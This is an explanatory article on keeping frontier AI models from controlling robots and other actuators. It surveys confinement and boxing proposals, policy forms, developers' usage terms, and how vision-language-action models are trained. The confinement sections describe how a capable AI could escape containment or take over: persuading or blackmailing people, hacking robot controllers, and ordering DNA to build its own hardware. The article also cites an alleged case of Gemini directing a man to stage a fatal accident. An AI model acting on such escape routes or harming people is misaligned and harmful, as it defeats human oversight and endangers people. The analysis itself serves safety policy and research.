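# Language models in commercial robots and the policy of keeping frontier AI away from actuators

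## Robots, language models and the idea of keeping AI away from motors

An actuator is a machine part that turns a signal into physical movement or force, such as a motor, a gripper, a valve or a car's steering system. One proposed safeguard against dangerous artificial intelligence is to keep AI systems, or at least the most capable ones, from commanding actuators, so that they cannot lift, push or drive anything by themselves. The safeguard has no settled name, but *actuator withholding* describes it well enough.

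For most of its history, the idea of keeping AI away from motors required nobody to give anything up, because the AI systems that worried people did not exist yet and the robots that did exist ran on a quite different kind of software. Companies now build robots that run on models derived from language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and since September 2026 general-purpose models have operated robot arms directly.

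### Robots and their software

A robot combines sensors, a computer and actuators. The sensors include cameras, force gauges and encoders (devices that measure the angle of each joint). The computer turns their measurements into commands, which the actuators carry out. This process is a loop. When an arm moves, the sensors measure its new position, and the computer uses that measurement to choose the next command. Many machines that aren't considered robots, such as a power station's cooling system, have the same loop, so a policy about actuators covers more than a policy about robots.

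For decades engineers wrote the software for this loop in three stages: perception, planning and motor control. Take an arm that moves cartons from a conveyor belt to a pallet. The perception program finds the edges of a carton in the camera image and works out where the carton lies and at what angle. The planning program then computes a series of joint angles that will bring the gripper to the carton, and the carton to the pallet, without the arm hitting its own frame. Motor control comes last and runs fastest, often hundreds of times a second or more. It compares the angle of each joint with the planned angle and adjusts the signal to the motor. A common recipe is the PID controller (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative), which computes the correction $u$ from the gap $e$ between the planned and the measured angle:

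$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up so far, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants until the arm stops where it should without overshooting or trembling.

Engineers traditionally built each stage by hand for one task. They can test each stage separately, and the resulting system can be very reliable. But if the belt carries sacks instead of cartons, the perception program finds no straight edges, the gripper closes in the wrong place, and much of the system has to be rewritten. None of the three programs represents what a carton is for or how it differs from a worker's arm, so factories put a fence around the robot.

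People had little reason to worry about the intentions of such a machine, since it could only follow a path somebody had laid out for it. The case for withholding actuators arises when a general model takes over some of the work, and large trained models can now perform any of the three stages, or all of them at once.

### Language models

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which developers train to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. They train it first on an enormous body of writing, then on examples and ratings of good answers, until it follows instructions and can hold a conversation or write a computer program. To let the model handle images, developers added a network that converts patches of a picture into the same kind of numerical lists the model uses for words, so that a photograph and a question about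 it can go in together. To let it use tools, they added something simpler, an ordinary program that detects requests the model writes in an agreed format, say for a web search, carries them out and adds the results to the model's input.

A language model with tools still produces only text, and that text has effects only because someone has connected the model to a program that acts on it. The program may fetch a web page or close a robot's gripper. Keeping a model away from actuators is therefore a decision about what to connect it to, and anyone who runs a capable model can decide differently.

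A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As models improve, a rule on "frontier models" applies to a different set of systems each year, and last year's frontier model may no longer be covered even though it is as capable as before.

An AI system is misaligned when it acts on goals, or shows tendencies, that its developers did not intend and would not accept. Misalignment differs from incompetence, since a misaligned system may do its work very well and cause more harm for that reason.

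### The idea of confinement

Proposals to confine a machine that might be misaligned are older than language models. By 1993 K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could safely examine and use the results of machines more intelligent than humans by confining them. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge reported this argument in *Technological Singularity* (1993) but rejected it, calling confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked his readers to imagine themselves locked in their homes, with a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the captors. Vinge had little doubt that, over several years of their own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release.

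The prisoner in this story escapes without any motors. The captors kept the prisoner for advice, so they read it, and the prisoner gets out because they act on it.

Later researchers tried to narrow the link. In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) examined the "Oracle AI", which does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition excludes the use of manipulators, the field's usual word for robot arms and similar devices, because moving an arm is not answering a question. They studied this design because the general problem of making a superhuman system safe, whatever its goals, had proved considerably harder than expected. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

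Bostrom said more about hardware in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which deals with machines that surpass people in general intelligence. He distinguishes methods that limit what such a machine can do from methods that shape its goals, and he counts "boxing", or confinement, among the limits. Physical boxing leaves the system only a few restricted output channels. Bostrom would deny the system access to manipulators outside the box and also remove those inside it, such as robotic arms, so that it could not build devices to breach the confinement.

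Bostrom noted that even a computer with no manipulators might generate radio waves by shuffling the electrons in its circuits, and that radio waves can influence nearby electronic equipment. A metal mesh around the machine would block them. But he was bothered by how easily a designer could have missed the problem, and by how many others like it might remain.

John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes an AI as a sensor, a processor and an actuator, which is close to an engineer's description of a robot. But he uses "actuator" more broadly than engineers do, to include text on a screen and the purchase of shares. An AI with no actuators in this broad sense would be useless; *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, notes in passing that an AI must interact with the world to be useful. The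 safeguard makes sense only if "actuator" is limited to movement and force, which a useful AI could conceivably do without.

Bostrom mildly favoured physical confinement because it is easy to implement, suits systems that were not designed with safety in mind, combines with most other methods, and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. He also saw two drawbacks. People may come to trust confinement too much, so he recommended treating it as an extra safeguard and relying on other precautions. Confinement also makes the machine less useful. Danaher, summarising the book for IEET, adds that some sponsors and developers may not be willing to accept this loss.

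### Borrowed hands

The rationale for withholding actuators from AI is that a model without them needs people or other machines to change anything in the physical world. The standard objection is that the model can get their help through persuasion and by acting through computer networks.

Bostrom himself states the strongest version of the objection. He grants in the book that a superintelligence will need an actuator at some point, but says "a single pair of helping human hands" would probably be enough to complete its preparations. To get such help, the system could break into the computers that run robotic manipulators and automated laboratories, persuade people to do physical work for it, or make money online and pay for services. He also retells a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, in which the machine emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise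 DNA to order. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to mix the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture becomes the first stage of a microscopic factory, which is the first hardware the machine owns.

In the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), Bostrom's publisher, Oxford University Press, asked him whether people should stop building robots. He answered that the worry in his book was not about robots as such: "It is not in the body that the danger lies". He located it in an AI's mind, which may be able to manipulate people into doing what it wants or into giving it the means to build its own technology.

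Keeping AI away from actuators protects more against less capable models, because a model without a body has to recruit people to act for it. Bostrom was writing about a system that can out-plan and out-persuade anyone it talks to. The lack of a robot arm would delay such a system only briefly, so the safeguard offers almost no protection against it. A system with more ordinary abilities may fail to find an accomplice, or may find one who reports it, and each person it has to recruit may notice that something is wrong.

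What an AI could gain by hacking robots also depends on what those robots can do. An arm that stacks cartons behind a fence would be much less useful to it than a mobile robot that can attempt many tasks. Bostrom considered something like this in 2014, when he listed drones and the automation of laboratories and factories among the developments that might help a future AI, though he doubted that any of them would make a difference in the end. He may well be right about a superintelligence, but against a weaker AI, one developer's decision to withhold actuators protects less as capable robots from other companies become common.

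Some readers of the book thought confinement hardly needed such elaborate discussion, because people can always switch a machine off. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who wanted more thought given to ways to cut a machine's power by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. In the interview with Oxford University Press, Bostrom replied that a capable agent would foresee the attempt and take precautions, and that even systems with no will of their own, such as the internet, can be hard to turn off. Clegg's remedy works best if the machine has no physical means of defending its power supply, so to that extent it depends on withholding actuators and can't replace that policy.

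### The price of the human intermediary

Bostrom advised people who want physical work from a powerful AI to ask it for a plan instead. In the book, he compared the oracle with what he called a genie, a system that carries out commands, and imagined a genie working inside a sealed volume. He doubted that anyone could trust the seal against a superintelligence with versatile manipulators and building materials. He was also unsure what direct access to manipulators would add, when the machine could produce a blueprint for people to inspect and carry out themselves. *Superintelligence 15*, another post from the reading group, summarizes the passage as advice to ask for blueprints instead of actions.

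Bostrom gave this advice because he thought the "gain in speed and convenience" from leaving out the human intermediary was hardly worth the loss of the stronger forms of boxing. That seems right for a single cautious project that wants, say, the design of a new machine, because the design is most of the value and people can build the machine at their own pace. It seems much less right for a firm that sells robots to warehouses. A robot that printed instructions for lifting a box and waited for a worker to lift it would save the customer nothing, since the customer is paying to do without the human intermediary.

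*Superintelligence 13* warns that boxing and similar limits may only delay a dangerous system, and that a controlled AI may fall behind an uncontrolled one as soon as somebody else is less careful. A political scientist who commented on the post complained that the whole discussion was about what "we" should do, when rival states and agencies with partly conflicting aims would make the real decisions. The post suggests several research projects, including one on how much pressure there will be to develop AI without such controls. In 2014 people could only speculate about this. Robots that run on language-model technology now make it possible to study whether a simple safeguard, keeping AI away from motors, can last when companies can profit by dropping it to make a product that customers want.

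## What counts as withholding actuators

Suppose a logistics company buys a robot to unload trucks and wants a frontier model to help run it. A rule that keeps AI away from actuators might forbid the whole project, or only forbid the model from moving the arms. It might also allow everything as long as a worker approves each step, or as long as the model isn't too capable. People who favour such a rule can mean any of these. Some versions would end the project, while others are so easy to comply with that AI developers have already put them in their terms of use.

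### Five forms

*Total withholding* means that no frontier model has any part in running a robot. The logistics company could still use hand-written software, and its staff could ask a chatbot about delivery schedules. But the model could not plan the robot's route or write the program that plans it. Every developer, robot maker and customer with access to a frontier model would have to comply. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers might notice a customer who sends pictures from a gripper's camera and gets arm movements back. If the model runs on the customer's own computer, nobody will notice without inspecting the robot.

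Under *motor-command withholding*, the model may plan or advise but may not issue the commands that move the machine. It could decide which carton comes off the truck first, while separate software computes the movements and sends the commands. The robot's software developers have to comply, since they decide where the model's output goes. An inspector could find a breach by checking logs of which program sent each command, if someone keeps them.

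*Approval withholding* requires a person to approve each physical action a model proposes. It binds the company that uses the robot, because that company employs the person. It is hard to decide what counts as one action. Approving "unload the truck" means approving thousands of movements without seeing them, but approving every grasp would take about as much work as unloading the truck by hand. Records would show missing approvals and approvals given too quickly for the person to have considered the action.

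Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, doesn't fully adopt this form. Its *Usage Policy*, in the version in force since November 12, 2026, allows hardware that could injure someone to act on a model's output without human approval, but sets special requirements for it. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the equipment must enforce limits on such things as speed and force independently of the model. These requirements don't apply if a qualified person reviews the commands before the equipment executes them.

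*Domain withholding* keeps AI off named classes of actuators, such as weapons or the safety systems of power plants, and does not restrict its use on others, including the truck unloader. The owners and makers of the listed machines have to comply. Many of those machines already need licences and inspections, so licensing bodies or inspectors could notice a breach.

Several developers have written such lists into their terms. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery", and the copy of the Llama 4 policy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, has the same clause. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for a system that plans robots' work, tells users not to use it in safety-critical settings such as healthcare and transportation. OpenAI's *Usage policies*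 (2026) have no clause specifically about robots, but they forbid weapons use. They also forbid automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas including critical infrastructure and product safety components, a rule that combines domain withholding with approval withholding.

The effectiveness of these terms depends on enforcement. Llama is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, so Meta can't monitor how people use it. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations. Anthropic has a team that monitors use and can suspend a customer's access. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

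*Top-model withholding* keeps the strongest models off robots and allows weaker or specialised ones. Only a handful of companies would have to comply, and they would also be best placed to notice a breach, as long as the strongest models run on their servers. They would need to agree on which models count as strongest and revise that list with every release.

The research organisation RAND has published a proposal close to this form. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) lists a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in robot controllers among the policies a government might consider. By AGI it means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The robots would run on narrower AI, specialised for navigation and the job at hand. The proposal would still allow an AGI to generate that narrower AI, so the strongest model could shape how the robot behaves.

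### Hard cases

The table applies these definitions to six cases. Two of them involve a pretrained controller and a vision-language-action model (VLA). The controller is a separate network that turns simple commands into coordinated joint movements. The VLA takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The table assumes that the home assistant runs on a frontier model and that the VLA in the car does not.

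| Case | Total | Motor-command | Approval | Domain | Top-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model writes controller code, which then runs without it | Breach | Complies | Complies if a person reviews the code first | Depends on the machine | Complies |
| A frontier model tells a pretrained controller to "pick up the cup" | Breach | Complies | Breach unless a person approves the command | Complies | Breach if the model is among the strongest |
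| A small robot model fine-tuned from a larger language model | Complies, unless the rule covers descendants | Complies, unless the rule covers descendants | Breach unless a person approves each action | Depends on the machine | Complies |
| A car steered by a VLA | Complies, unless the rule covers descendants | Complies, unless the rule covers descendants | Breach | Breach if the list includes cars | Complies |
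| A home assistant that can unlock a door | Breach | Breach | Complies if the resident confirms | Breach if the list includes locks | Breach if the model is among the strongest |
| A person who carries out a model's instructions | Complies | Complies | Complies | Complies | Complies |

In the first case, the model is no longer involved when the robot starts, but what it wrote determines every movement. Vermeer and colleagues seem to have seen this gap, because they also list a ban on AGI building or downloading robot controllers without direct human authorisation and supervision. A reviewer can check a few hundred lines of code tolerably well, but learns very little from reading the millions of numbers in a neural network that the model has trained. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How frontier AI models could leapfrog robotics progress* describes two ways in which future frontier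 models might speed up robotics. They could control robots themselves, which top-model withholding blocks, or they could greatly improve how developers train robot models, which it doesn't block.

A policy of total withholding has to specify whether it covers small robot models derived from language models. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) describes a VLA that Google built on Gemma, its family of small language models, to run on the robot itself. It would not be considered a frontier model. Exempting such models would allow a great many robots. If the policy covers them, it has to define how much descent from a language model counts, and it will restrict models that, apart from controlling a robot arm, are no more capable than a chatbot from some years ago.

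A self-driving car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres each second, so a driver who had to approve every turn of the wheel would approve most of them too late. A driver who watches and takes over when necessary is supervising the car, which is a weaker form of control than approving each turn.

The door is a simpler case than the cup because a lock has only one motor and two positions. "Unlock" is therefore already a motor command, so a rule that withholds motor commands forbids it, even though the same rule lets a model direct a whole humanoid through a pretrained controller. The door is also hard to classify under a list. Anthropic's list of high-risk actions mentions locks that could confine a person, and it exempts household devices if the worst outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. Unlocking a front door for a burglar fits neither provision, because it confines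 nobody and can cause worse than inconvenience.

Every form of withholding still lets a model act through a person who follows its instructions, as Bostrom objected. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* cites a case now in litigation, in which Google's Gemini allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck and eliminate the witnesses. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. If the allegation is true, no form of withholding would have forbidden the exchange, but the plan depended on the man's willingness to wait, whereas a robot would have stayed.

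### A rule that a model can obey while in charge

The cup case points to a serious weakness in motor-command withholding. The model at the truck could receive images from the robot's camera and send a pretrained controller a series of short commands: walk to the tailgate, pick up the blue carton, put it on the left pallet. The controller would work out the joint angles, keep the robot upright and adjust its grip. The model would still choose the carton and the pallet, and decide whether to carry on when a worker steps in between, even though it never commands a motor. If it decided to drop the carton on the worker, the controller would carry out the movement and keep the robot balanced.

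*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of connecting models to robots and concluded that a model can act capably without driving the joints if it has "access to a competent controller". The model then directs the robot much as a passenger directs a taxi without holding the wheel. A taxi driver, however, will refuse to drive into a crowd, whereas a pretrained controller has learned how to move but not when to refuse.

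Google sells Gemini Robotics ER, a model that can direct a robot through other software. Its documentation describes how the model splits "put the apple in the bowl" into locating, grasping and placing, then calls the robot's own functions or runs code it has generated. It can also hand the movements to a vision-language-action model (VLA). A customer could truthfully report that Gemini sends no motor commands.

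Vermeer and colleagues expect that even companies that mean to obey the law may build systems that fit the wording of a ban but miss its purpose. A stricter rule might forbid the model from issuing short commands as well as joint angles. But a plan that software carries out is a list of short commands, so the stricter rule would also forbid planning, and motor-command withholding would become total withholding. If a person reads the list before the software carries it out, the policy becomes approval withholding. Motor-command withholding is a distinct policy only where the software below the model can reject a dangerous command, and in that case the software provides the protection.

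### Policy, norm and incapacity

For years language models controlled hardly any robots, mostly because they weren't capable of it, not because developers held them back. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, recalls a common view among researchers that the models might help with high-level planning but were too slow to react, and too poor at understanding space and physics, for full control. The scarcity of such robots in those years is therefore no evidence of whether a rule against them would hold.

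Withholding is a policy when someone decides not to connect a model to actuators and can enforce that decision, as a developer can with models on its own servers. It is a norm when many parties expect it of one another, so that a company that connects a model anyway has to explain itself. Inability to control actuators is different because it ends when the models improve. A policy can remain after that if the people behind it still want it, and so can a norm if enough parties still expect it.

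OpenAI's behaviour since the improvement in 2026 is a fair test of whether a norm existed. The company released GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, on September 3. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI robotics employee connected it to a cheap robot arm the following week and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. His post about it went viral. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that in November the company moved its robotics researchers to other teams as its general-purpose models started running robots. This is hard to reconcile with a norm of keeping the strongest models off robots.

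Google built Gemini Robotics ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from its faster and lighter line. Robots need quick answers, which explains that choice at least as well as caution does.

No laboratory or government seems to have adopted total withholding, an idea that comes from theory. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that people could turn essentially any AGI into an oracle by constraining its interaction with the real world. Laboratories' own safety commitments have concentrated on other dangers. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the thresholds at which its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards, which cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. None is specifically about access to robots, although the threshold for misaligned AI might apply to a misaligned model in charge of dangerous machinery.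 Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) added conditions on autonomous physical actions but did not forbid them.

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND suggest bans to policymakers, but they doubt that broad bans on robots would be desirable or feasible outside the most sensitive settings. Existing legal bans cover particular machines and uses, so they count as domain withholding. Papers on oracle AI assume total withholding in order to study what could still go wrong.

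### The erosion argument

If somebody did adopt a general rule against connecting frontier models to robots, commercial pressure might wear it away. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Frontier models, or models made from them, can operate robots.
2. Companies sell such robots and customers use them, and unreliability will not hold them back for long.
3. Firms gain by making the connection.
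4. No party that is able to refuse the connection can refuse it for everyone.

Therefore general withholding will not last.

"General" here means that the rule covers ordinary commercial robots, not just a few sensitive kinds. The first premise is well supported, at least as a claim about what is possible. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which frontier models controlled a simulated humanoid, a month after the firm's first tests with physical arms. The words "or models made from them" matter because a warehouse full of robots that run on small VLAs counts against total withholding only if the rule covers descendants. Someone who cares only about the strongest models could see no breach there.

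The fourth premise also has a gap. No single country could have ended the use of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and firms profited from selling them, yet governments together phased most of them out. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that the parties who could refuse won't manage to refuse jointly. Isola gives one reason to think joint refusal would be difficult here. An internet-connected robot may need only the user's permission and a software update that opens its sensors and controls to a model, so very many people can make the connection.

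The argument may be weaker against narrower forms of withholding. A developer that keeps its model out of the shutdown systems of nuclear plants gives up very little revenue, so the third premise has less force against domain withholding. Top-model withholding requires only a few companies to agree, which makes joint refusal easier to imagine, though OpenAI would have to reverse its position.

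## How a language model is turned into a robot controller

A robot maker that wants its machine to follow plain-language orders can use a vision-language-action model (VLA) instead of connecting the machine to a chatbot. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAs as the leading approach for robots that handle objects. Developers make a VLA by taking a model that already handles pictures and text and training it further on recordings of robots at work.

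The first premise of the erosion argument covers models made from frontier models. How well a VLA fits that description depends on which model its developers start from and how much of that model remains after training.

### Collecting demonstrations

Developers start with a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), usually a small one. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), which describes an open-source robot system, lists starting models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network), most with 2 to 4 billion. In *π0* (2024), Black, Brown and colleagues at the start-up Physical Intelligence used PaliGemma, an open model with 3 billion parameters, partly because a small model can respond fast enough to control a robot in real time.

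Next the developers need recordings of the work. They usually make these by teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot remotely while a computer stores the camera images, joint angles and the person's commands many times a second. Someone then labels each recording with an instruction such as "fold the shirt". At 50 commands a second, one minute of recording gives 3,000 examples of a situation and the movement a person chose. Black and colleagues collected about 10,000 hours of such recordings and added a public collection from 22 robots.

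An hour of teleoperation takes an hour of somebody's work, so developers look for substitutes. The chip company NVIDIA had only 88 hours of its own teleoperation for GR00T N1, a VLA for humanoid robots. According to *GR00T N1* (2025), the company trained video generators on those 88 hours and used them to produce 827 hours of artificial robot video. Video contains no motor commands, so other networks estimated the movements by comparing earlier frames with later ones. A simulator added the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours.

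The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi collected most of its training data without robots. People carried out tasks in homes, shops and factories using handheld grippers and head-mounted or similar cameras, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports a total of more than 100,000 hours. A vision-language model labelled the whole collection in about two weeks, describing what changed in each clip. Xiaomi then trained its robot-control model on roughly 10,000 further hours, most of them from real robots, so that it would move robot arms and follow instructions as people phrase them.

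The model learns by imitation. It receives the images and the instruction and outputs a movement, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to bring that movement closer to the recorded one. The model gets no separate goal and no penalty for doing harm. Black and colleagues point out that training only on flawless recordings works poorly, because they contain few mistakes and so don't show how to recover from one. They train first on a large collection of recordings of uneven quality, then on a smaller, carefully selected one.

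The remaining problem is that a language model outputs tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, while a robot needs numbers.

### Movements written as tokens

Google DeepMind's RT-2, the model that gave VLAs their name, used tokens for the numbers as well. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) divided the range of each movement into 256 equal intervals, or bins, and trained the model to output bin numbers. Each command has eight such values. Three give the distance the hand moves along each axis, and three give its rotation. The other two set the gripper and signal whether the task is finished.

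Suppose the hand can move at most 5 cm in either direction in one step, so that a movement $x$ along one axis lies between $x_{\min} = -5$ and $x_{\max} = 5$. The bin width $w$, the bin number $k$ and the movement $\hat{x}$ that the robot finally makes are

$$w = \frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{256}, \qquad k = \left\lfloor \frac{x - x_{\min}}{w} \right\rfloor, \qquad \hat{x} = x_{\min} + \left(k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) w$$

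where the half brackets mean rounding down. Here $w$ is about 0.039 cm. If the person moved the hand 1.30 cm, then $6.30 / w \approx 161.3$, and the movement falls in bin 161. To get back to centimetres, the robot's software takes the middle of that bin, which is about 1.309 cm. The rounding error is a little under 0.1 mm, and it can never exceed half a bin, or about 0.2 mm. That is accurate enough to pick up a cup, and since the robot takes a new picture before its next step, it can correct small errors as it goes.

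However, the accuracy depends on the range. If a single recording contains a sudden 50 cm movement and the developers stretch the range to include it, every bin becomes ten times as wide and the worst error grows to 2 mm. *OpenVLA* (2024), which describes an open-source successor to RT-2, avoids this by fitting the bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded movements, so a few outliers don't widen them.

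The vocabulary also needs 256 tokens to represent the bins. One of the two models that Brohan and colleagues adapted already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. In the other they overwrote the 256 tokens that it used least, and OpenVLA's developers did the same with Meta's Llama 2. From then on, training works just as it does for text. The program minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\left(k_i \mid o, \ell, k_1, \dots, k_{i-1}\right)$$

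where $k_i$ is the bin of the $i$-th number in the recorded command, $N$ is how many numbers a command has, $o$ is the camera image, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that bin. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the bins that the person's movement fell into.

Existing software for training language models already does nearly everything this approach requires. OpenVLA's developers trained their model on 970,000 demonstrations in 14 days, using 64 data-centre graphics processors. A well-funded university group could afford that.

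Generating movements as tokens is slow. OpenVLA has to generate seven tokens, one after another, for each movement, and it produces about six movements a second on a good consumer graphics card. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran in a data centre, received images over a network and produced one to three movements a second. The loss function is also crude. When the correct bin is 161, it treats bin 162 as just as wrong as bin 20. Later developers moved away from tokens. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a version of OpenVLA in which a small added network replaces the layer that chose tokens and outputs the movement as ordinary numbers.

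### Movements drawn from noise

Black and colleagues kept the vision-language model and added what they call an action expert, a separate set of 300 million parameters that handles only the robot's joint angles and movements. It outputs 50 movements at once, which is one second of motion at the model's top rate.

The action expert learns by flow matching, a relative of the method by which many image generators turn random speckle into a picture. During training, the program takes a recorded chunk $A_t$, draws a block of random numbers $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

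$$A_t^{\tau} = \tau A_t + (1 - \tau)\,\epsilon$$

The network receives the mixture and has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded movement. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \left\lVert v_\theta(A_t^{\tau}, o_t) - (A_t - \epsilon) \right\rVert^2 \,\right]$$

with these symbols:

- $A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+49}]$ is the recorded chunk that starts at time $t$, and each $a$ is one complete command to the robot.
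- $o_t$ is the observation at that time: two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles.
- $\epsilon$ is noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture, from pure noise at 0 to the recorded movement at 1.
- $v_\theta$ is the network's output, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over recordings, noise and values of $\tau$, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of squared differences.

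(Black and colleagues print the target as $\epsilon - A_t$, and *GR00T N1* repeats it. But their own rule for generating movements, given next, works only with the sign used here.)

To control the robot, the program starts from fresh noise at $\tau = 0$ and follows the network's directions in small steps of size $\delta$:

$$A_t^{\tau + \delta} = A_t^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A_t^{\tau}, o_t)$$

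Black and colleagues use ten steps, so $\delta = 0.1$. If the noise for one number in the chunk is −0.7 and the right movement is 1.3, the direction is 1.3 − (−0.7) = 2.0. Each step adds 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2, so the number reaches 1.3 after ten steps. A real network has to estimate the direction from the images and the instruction, and its estimate changes from step to step.

Starting from random noise helps when there are several good ways to do a task. If half the demonstrators reached around a mug on the left and half on the right, a network that learns to output one best guess may average the two paths and make the robot knock over the mug. With flow matching, some starting noise leads to the left path and some to the right.

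Chunks also mean that the model doesn't have to run for every movement. Adamopoulos and colleagues report that a robot using π0 calls the model every half second, and that each call takes at most a tenth of a second. At full speed the robot therefore carries out about half of each chunk before a new one replaces the rest. Between calls it follows numbers computed from an older picture, so if someone reaches into its path, the VLA can't react until the next call.

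### A slow model above a fast one

A large network can recognise more objects and follow more instructions than a small one, but it takes longer to respond. A robot hand moving at one metre a second travels about 12 cm between updates if the controller runs eight times a second, and 5 mm if it runs 200 times a second. Many developers therefore divide the work between a large, slow model and a small, fast one. A goal such as "put the bowl in the cupboard" stays the same for many seconds, so the slow model can handle it, while the fast one responds if the bowl starts to slip.

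GR00T N1 has 2.2 billion parameters, of which 1.34 billion belong to its vision-language model. That model runs 10 times a second, and a flow-matching network below it produces movements at 120 a second. *Helix*, from the robot company Figure, describes a VLA for the upper body of a humanoid, with a wider gap in size and speed between the two networks. Its open-weight vision-language model has 7 billion parameters and runs seven to nine times a second, while the other network has only 80 million and runs 200 times a second. Figure trained both together on about 500 hours of teleoperation, without flow matching, by reducing the difference between the output and the recorded movement.

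Helix's slow model sends its fast one a latent vector, a list of numbers whose meaning comes from training the two networks together. The fast network uses each vector for roughly 25 commands, until a new one arrives. Unlike a written plan, a log of these vectors wouldn't show an inspector what the slow model had instructed the fast one to do.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network, added for walking. It has 10 million parameters and runs 1,000 times a second, keeping the robot balanced as it carries out the movements output by the network that runs 200 times a second. The third network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. It is a pretrained controller in the sense used earlier, and Figure trained it in simulation to reproduce recorded human movement, without a language model.

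### Designs in late 2026

Most current VLAs are refinements of π0. Adamopoulos and colleagues describe the common pattern as a vision-language model followed by an action network that produces 10 to 50 movements per call. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 follows this pattern closely, with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL as the vision-language model and a flow-matching action network that needs five steps instead of π0's ten. Xiaomi also trained the vision-language model to propose movements itself, which made the whole system learn faster. But the action network performed worse when it had access to these proposals, probably because it copied them and relied less on the scene, so Xiaomi had to hide them from it.

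Google DeepMind separates the reasoning model from the VLA altogether. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models that the company released in July 2026. Gemini Robotics 2, the VLA, can control a whole humanoid, including its legs and fingers. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model described earlier, directs the VLA through tasks that last several minutes and checks whether each step succeeded. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot, for places without a reliable network. Developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

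On November 10, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new version of the VLA, also called Gemini Robotics 2.5, which keeps this division of work. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in which a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers. The ER model kept track of the overall job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

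The ER model outputs only text, so its part in such a job can leave a record that people can read, unlike the vectors in Helix. That makes the Google design easier to supervise, at least down to the individual step, below which there are only movements.

Amazon's robot model FAR-1 has 62 billion parameters, far more than most robot models. The largest version of RT-2 in 2023 had slightly fewer, and its developers had to run it from a data centre.

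An alternative to the VLA is the world-action model. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) uses this name for systems that combine a prediction of what the scene will look like next with a choice of movements. Many of them start from a video generator. In effect, the model predicts a short video of the task going well and derives the movements that would produce it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues for this approach in a blog post on shop robots. It says that a VLA goes straight from camera images to motor commands, so it can't anticipate the consequences of its actions, and that this limits how well it copes with new situations. AWS has cloud services to sell to robot companies, but the objection fits the way VLAs learn, since the loss functions above compare movements and don't measure whether the model can predict their effects.

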